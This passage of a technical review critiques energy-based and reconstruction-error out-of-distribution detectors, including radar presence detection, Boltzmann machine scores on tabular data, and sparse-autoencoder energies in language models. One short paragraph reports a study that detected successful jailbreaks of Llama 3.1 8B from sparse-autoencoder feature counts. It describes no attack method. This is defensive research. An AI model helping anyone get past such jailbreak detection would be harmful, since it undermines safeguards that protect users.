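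Outlier Exposure also fails with one class. It trains the model to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, but with only one class that probability is 1, the same target as for ID images. With ResNet-50, its AUROC was 7.99%. Reversing the sign of the score would give 92.01%, higher than any AUROC in the comparison. On these data, a score with no clear meaning can evidently separate people from objects very well in one direction or the other, so latent energy's result is less impressive than it looks.

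### HOOD

*HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023), the same group's next presence detector, aims to detect people who stand, sit or lie still, including when objects move nearby. A room with moving objects but no people counts as OOD. The detector does not use latent energy.

HOOD receives one range-Doppler image for large movements and another for small ones such as breathing. Each image has its own encoder and two decoders, one trained on standing people and one on sitting people. For each posture, the detector adds the reconstruction errors of the two images. It reports an empty room only if both sums exceed their thresholds, so it mistakes an object for a person if the decoders for either posture reconstruct it well. Each threshold is set to accept 90% of the ID frames for its posture.

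HOOD reached an AUROC of 95.71% for standing people and 93.02% for people sitting or lying down. Energy scores from three ResNet classifiers had AUROCs of 47.0% to 71.5% for standing people and 48.5% to 54.6% for people sitting or lying down. The classifiers had two classes, so they could learn some features, but telling standing from sitting does not require features that distinguish a person from a fan.

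Much of HOOD's performance comes from adding up 200 consecutive frames (ten seconds of signal) before the images enter the network. Without this step, its AUROC falls to 85.14% for standing and 76.07% for sitting or lying. The best competing method on standing people, which compares an input's features with those of random noise, reached 90.77%.

### A Boltzmann machine's energy for tables

Junichiro Niimi tested directly whether an energy adds information to reconstruction error, in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026). The energy comes from a deep Boltzmann machine, a network of binary units with a visible layer v for the data and two hidden layers h₁ and h₂:

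E(v, h₁, h₂) = −vᵀW₁h₁ − h₁ᵀW₂h₂ − bᵀv − c₁ᵀh₁ − c₂ᵀh₂.

The energy is low when units joined by positive weights are active together. The states of the hidden units are unknown for a new input, so the model estimates the probability μ that each one is active, in ten updates. The score is the energy E(v, μ). Because the visible units are binary, Niimi turned each category into its own bit and sorted each numerical column into about five ranges. The reconstruction error comes from a separate autoencoder trained on the same bits.

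In *Outlier Detection on Mixed-Type Data*, Do, Tran and colleagues (2016) had already used a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a single hidden layer, to detect outliers in tables. They summed over all the states of the hidden units to get a free energy, which equals the model's negative log-density plus a constant. *Multilevel Anomaly Detection for Mixed Data* (2016) extended this to an ensemble of detectors at several levels of abstraction.

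Niimi used two datasets, Bank Marketing and NSL-KDD. Bank Marketing describes 45,211 customers whom a Portuguese bank contacted about a deposit account. Niimi treated the 11.7% who subscribed as anomalies, although they are only a minority of the customers. NSL-KDD contains 74,826 network connections, of which 10% are denial-of-service attacks. Niimi trained every detector on normal examples only and repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds.

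### How much the energy adds

Niimi measured how well a second score complements the autoencoder's reconstruction error by the change in AUROC when the two are combined. The main combination rule averages their percentile ranks. The autoencoder alone had an AUROC of 73.1% on Bank Marketing and 99.3% on NSL-KDD. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Second score | Bank: alone | Bank: change | NSL-KDD: alone | NSL-KDD: change |
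|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann energy | 71.3 | +1.4 | 99.5 | +0.2 |
| Boltzmann reconstruction error | 71.4 | +0.4 | 99.5 | +0.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 68.5 | −1.3 | 98.4 | −0.3 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 67.3 | −1.5 | 76.7 | −3.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 65.0 | −1.8 | 94.0 | −1.6 |
| COPOD | 63.7 | −3.0 | 96.1 | −1.0 |
| ECOD | 63.7 | −3.1 | 96.8 | −0.8 |
| Isolation Forest | 61.5 | −3.9 | 96.4 | −0.4 |
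| One-class SVM | 61.0 | −4.4 | 98.3 | −0.4 |

Adding the energy improved the autoencoder's results on both datasets, with p-values of 0.008 and below 10⁻⁸. On NSL-KDD, the gain of 0.2 points removes about 30% of the remaining ranking errors, but adding the Boltzmann machine's own reconstruction error helped equally. Only the Bank Marketing results suggest that the energy helps more than that reconstruction error, and the paper reports the p-value for this difference as 0.07 in one place and 0.09 in another.

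Niimi concludes that only the scores from the Boltzmann machine contain information that the autoencoder lacks, but the other scores may have failed to help because they were weaker. If we treat the scores as Gaussian, as in the earlier example, the Bank Marketing averages give a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the autoencoder's error and the Boltzmann energy. They give about the same correlation for Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a central point in a learned feature space. At that correlation, a second score with equal weight needs an AUROC of about 69% to help. Of the two, only the Boltzmann energy exceeds this, although Deep SVDD may differ from the autoencoder just as much. A smaller weight might have made Deep SVDD useful, but Niimi tested other weights only for the Boltzmann energy.

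That test used a weighted sum of the two standardised scores and reached 74.3% on Bank Marketing, compared with 74.5% for averaged ranks. Niimi chose the weight for each seed from the results of the other seeds and describes this as free of leakage. But every seed has the same anomalies, so their labels influenced the weight. Averaging ranks needs no labels, so its gain does not have this problem.

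A more serious weakness is that Niimi scored the full datasets, including the normal examples used for training. Models often give lower scores to examples they have trained on, which inflates AUROC. The Boltzmann machine and the other neural networks trained on 90% of the normal examples, while the remaining five detectors trained on 8,000, or about 20% of the normal examples in Bank Marketing, so those five probably benefited less. Testing on held-back normal examples would show how much of the lead over those five detectors remains and whether combining scores still helps.

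### Which parts of the Boltzmann machine matter

The second hidden layer appears unnecessary. Over 20 seeds, a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one hidden layer, had an AUROC of 72.1% on Bank Marketing and 99.52% on NSL-KDD, compared with 71.3% and 99.49% for the deep version. Niimi had chosen the deep version after running each design once on Bank Marketing, where it scored 73.7% and the restricted machine scored 73.2%. Wider, narrower and deeper networks scored only 61% to 68% in those runs.

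The score E(v, μ) also omits the entropy H(μ), which measures how uncertain the hidden units are. The usual approximation to the free energy is E(v, μ) − H(μ), which is exact with a single hidden layer and then equals the free energy that Do and colleagues used. Niimi found that the average entropy was 6.48 for anomalies and 6.04 for normal customers. Subtracting H would therefore lower the scores of anomalies more, on average, than those of normal examples.

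Including the entropy, which makes the score follow the model's density exactly, made almost no difference to detection. On Bank Marketing, it lowered the AUROC of the deep machine from 71.3% to 71.1% and raised that of the restricted one from 72.1% to 72.2%. Following the density exactly made similarly little difference for the GEM detector of Morteza and Li.

Niimi argues that the energy helps because it takes combinations of columns into account. To measure this, Niimi replaced two columns of a customer's record with their most common values and checked whether the energy changed by the sum of the changes from replacing each column alone. For many pairs, especially job and education, it did not. Niimi also argues that reconstruction error cannot reveal such combinations because it is summed column by column. But an autoencoder uses all the columns to rebuild each one, so its error depends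 on combinations too. Niimi could have tested the explanation by repeating the measurement on the autoencoder, but did not.

The Boltzmann machine took 176 seconds to train on Bank Marketing, compared with 17 for the autoencoder. Once trained, it adds only about a third to the time needed to score each customer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, by a vector that successive layers update. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds such a vector x from a list of features z:

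z = ReLU(Wx + b), x′ = Dz.

A sparse autoencoder has more latent features than inputs, unlike the autoencoders described so far, but only a few are active at once. Researchers use it because individual features often correspond to recognisable concepts. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two ways to limit active features. Soft sparsity adds a penalty on z to the training loss, while hard sparsity keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

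Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use soft sparsity, with the loss |x − Dz|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ. They reason that an unfamiliar text should activate more features, or rarer ones, and leave a larger reconstruction error. A hard limit would fix the number of active features and hide part of this effect. Their "energy score" adds the two signs of unfamiliarity:

F(x) = |x − Dz|²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ].

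Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. A feature of strength 2 adds 9.2 to the energy if it is active on 1% of examples and 4.4 if it is active on 10%. If it is active on 60%, it lowers the energy by 0.8.

If every feature were either on or off and independent of the others, the second term would equal the negative log-probability of the feature pattern plus a constant. But real features vary in strength, so the score measures the total strength of rare features rather than their number. One feature with a strength of 2 adds as much to the score as two equally rare features with a strength of 1.

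Suresh and colleagues' results suggest that the two terms of their energy are on different scales, although they say their scaling makes them similar. Dividing by s gives the reconstruction term a median of 1 on the training data, but the average energy of ordinary text was 527.9. Unless the two figures use different units, nearly all the energy comes from the features. Tonin and colleagues' full energy would then have the same problem, since one term dominated its sum too.

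### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

For their main experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They then chose a share of the words and added one typo to each. The model had seen almost no typos, so these texts were clearly OOD. With a typo in every word, the seventh of the model's eight layers activated nearly 30% more features. With typos in half the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. The average was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

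The table gives AUROC in per cent for separating clean stories from stories with typos:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder energy | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2 | 98.2 |
| Entropy | 57.3 | 78.4 |

At the lower rate of typos, the energy and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only −0.07. Combining them might well work better than using either alone, but Suresh and colleagues did not test this. They also do not give separate results for the reconstruction error and the feature term, so the table cannot show whether adding the two improved detection.

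The energy also helped to select training data. When the model was fine-tuned on stories with typos, its final loss was over 3% lower with stories above the 70th percentile of energy than with those below the 10th.

The evidence on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, uses counts of active features rather than the energy. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model, successful jailbreaks activated on average 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. A detector based on the number of extra features distinguished them with 67.8% accuracy.

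### Comparison with a logit energy

A logit energy falls when an output becomes large, whereas the score of Suresh and colleagues rises when a rare feature becomes strong. Their score also requires a second trained network and the frequency of every feature, but it can be computed before the model produces an output. The two scores could easily disagree, for example when a model predicts the next letter of a misspelt word with great confidence while the typo activates rare features inside the model. Suresh and colleagues do not compare their score with a logit energy.

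Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) do make such a comparison for image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, though with a different score. They train sparse autoencoders on several layers and measure how closely an image's features match the average features of its predicted class. They discard the decoder after training, so detection doesn't use reconstruction error.

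With ImageNet as ID data and eight OOD sets, their average AUROC on a vision transformer was 92.4%, compared with 70.8% for Liu and colleagues' logit energy. Most of this gap is due to logit energy performing poorly on that network, since the Mahalanobis detector reached 89.4%. On a ResNet-50, their average was 89.6% and logit energy's was 87.1%, but logit energy did better on the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

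Oh and colleagues use the word "energy" for yet another quantity. They take the features that are usually strongest for the predicted class, divide their activations by the total, and compare the resulting proportions P with the class's average proportions Q:

Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

This "energy profile divergence" is zero when the proportions match. Oh and colleagues also found that OOD images activate these features more weakly than ID images do, but dividing by the total removes that difference from the score.
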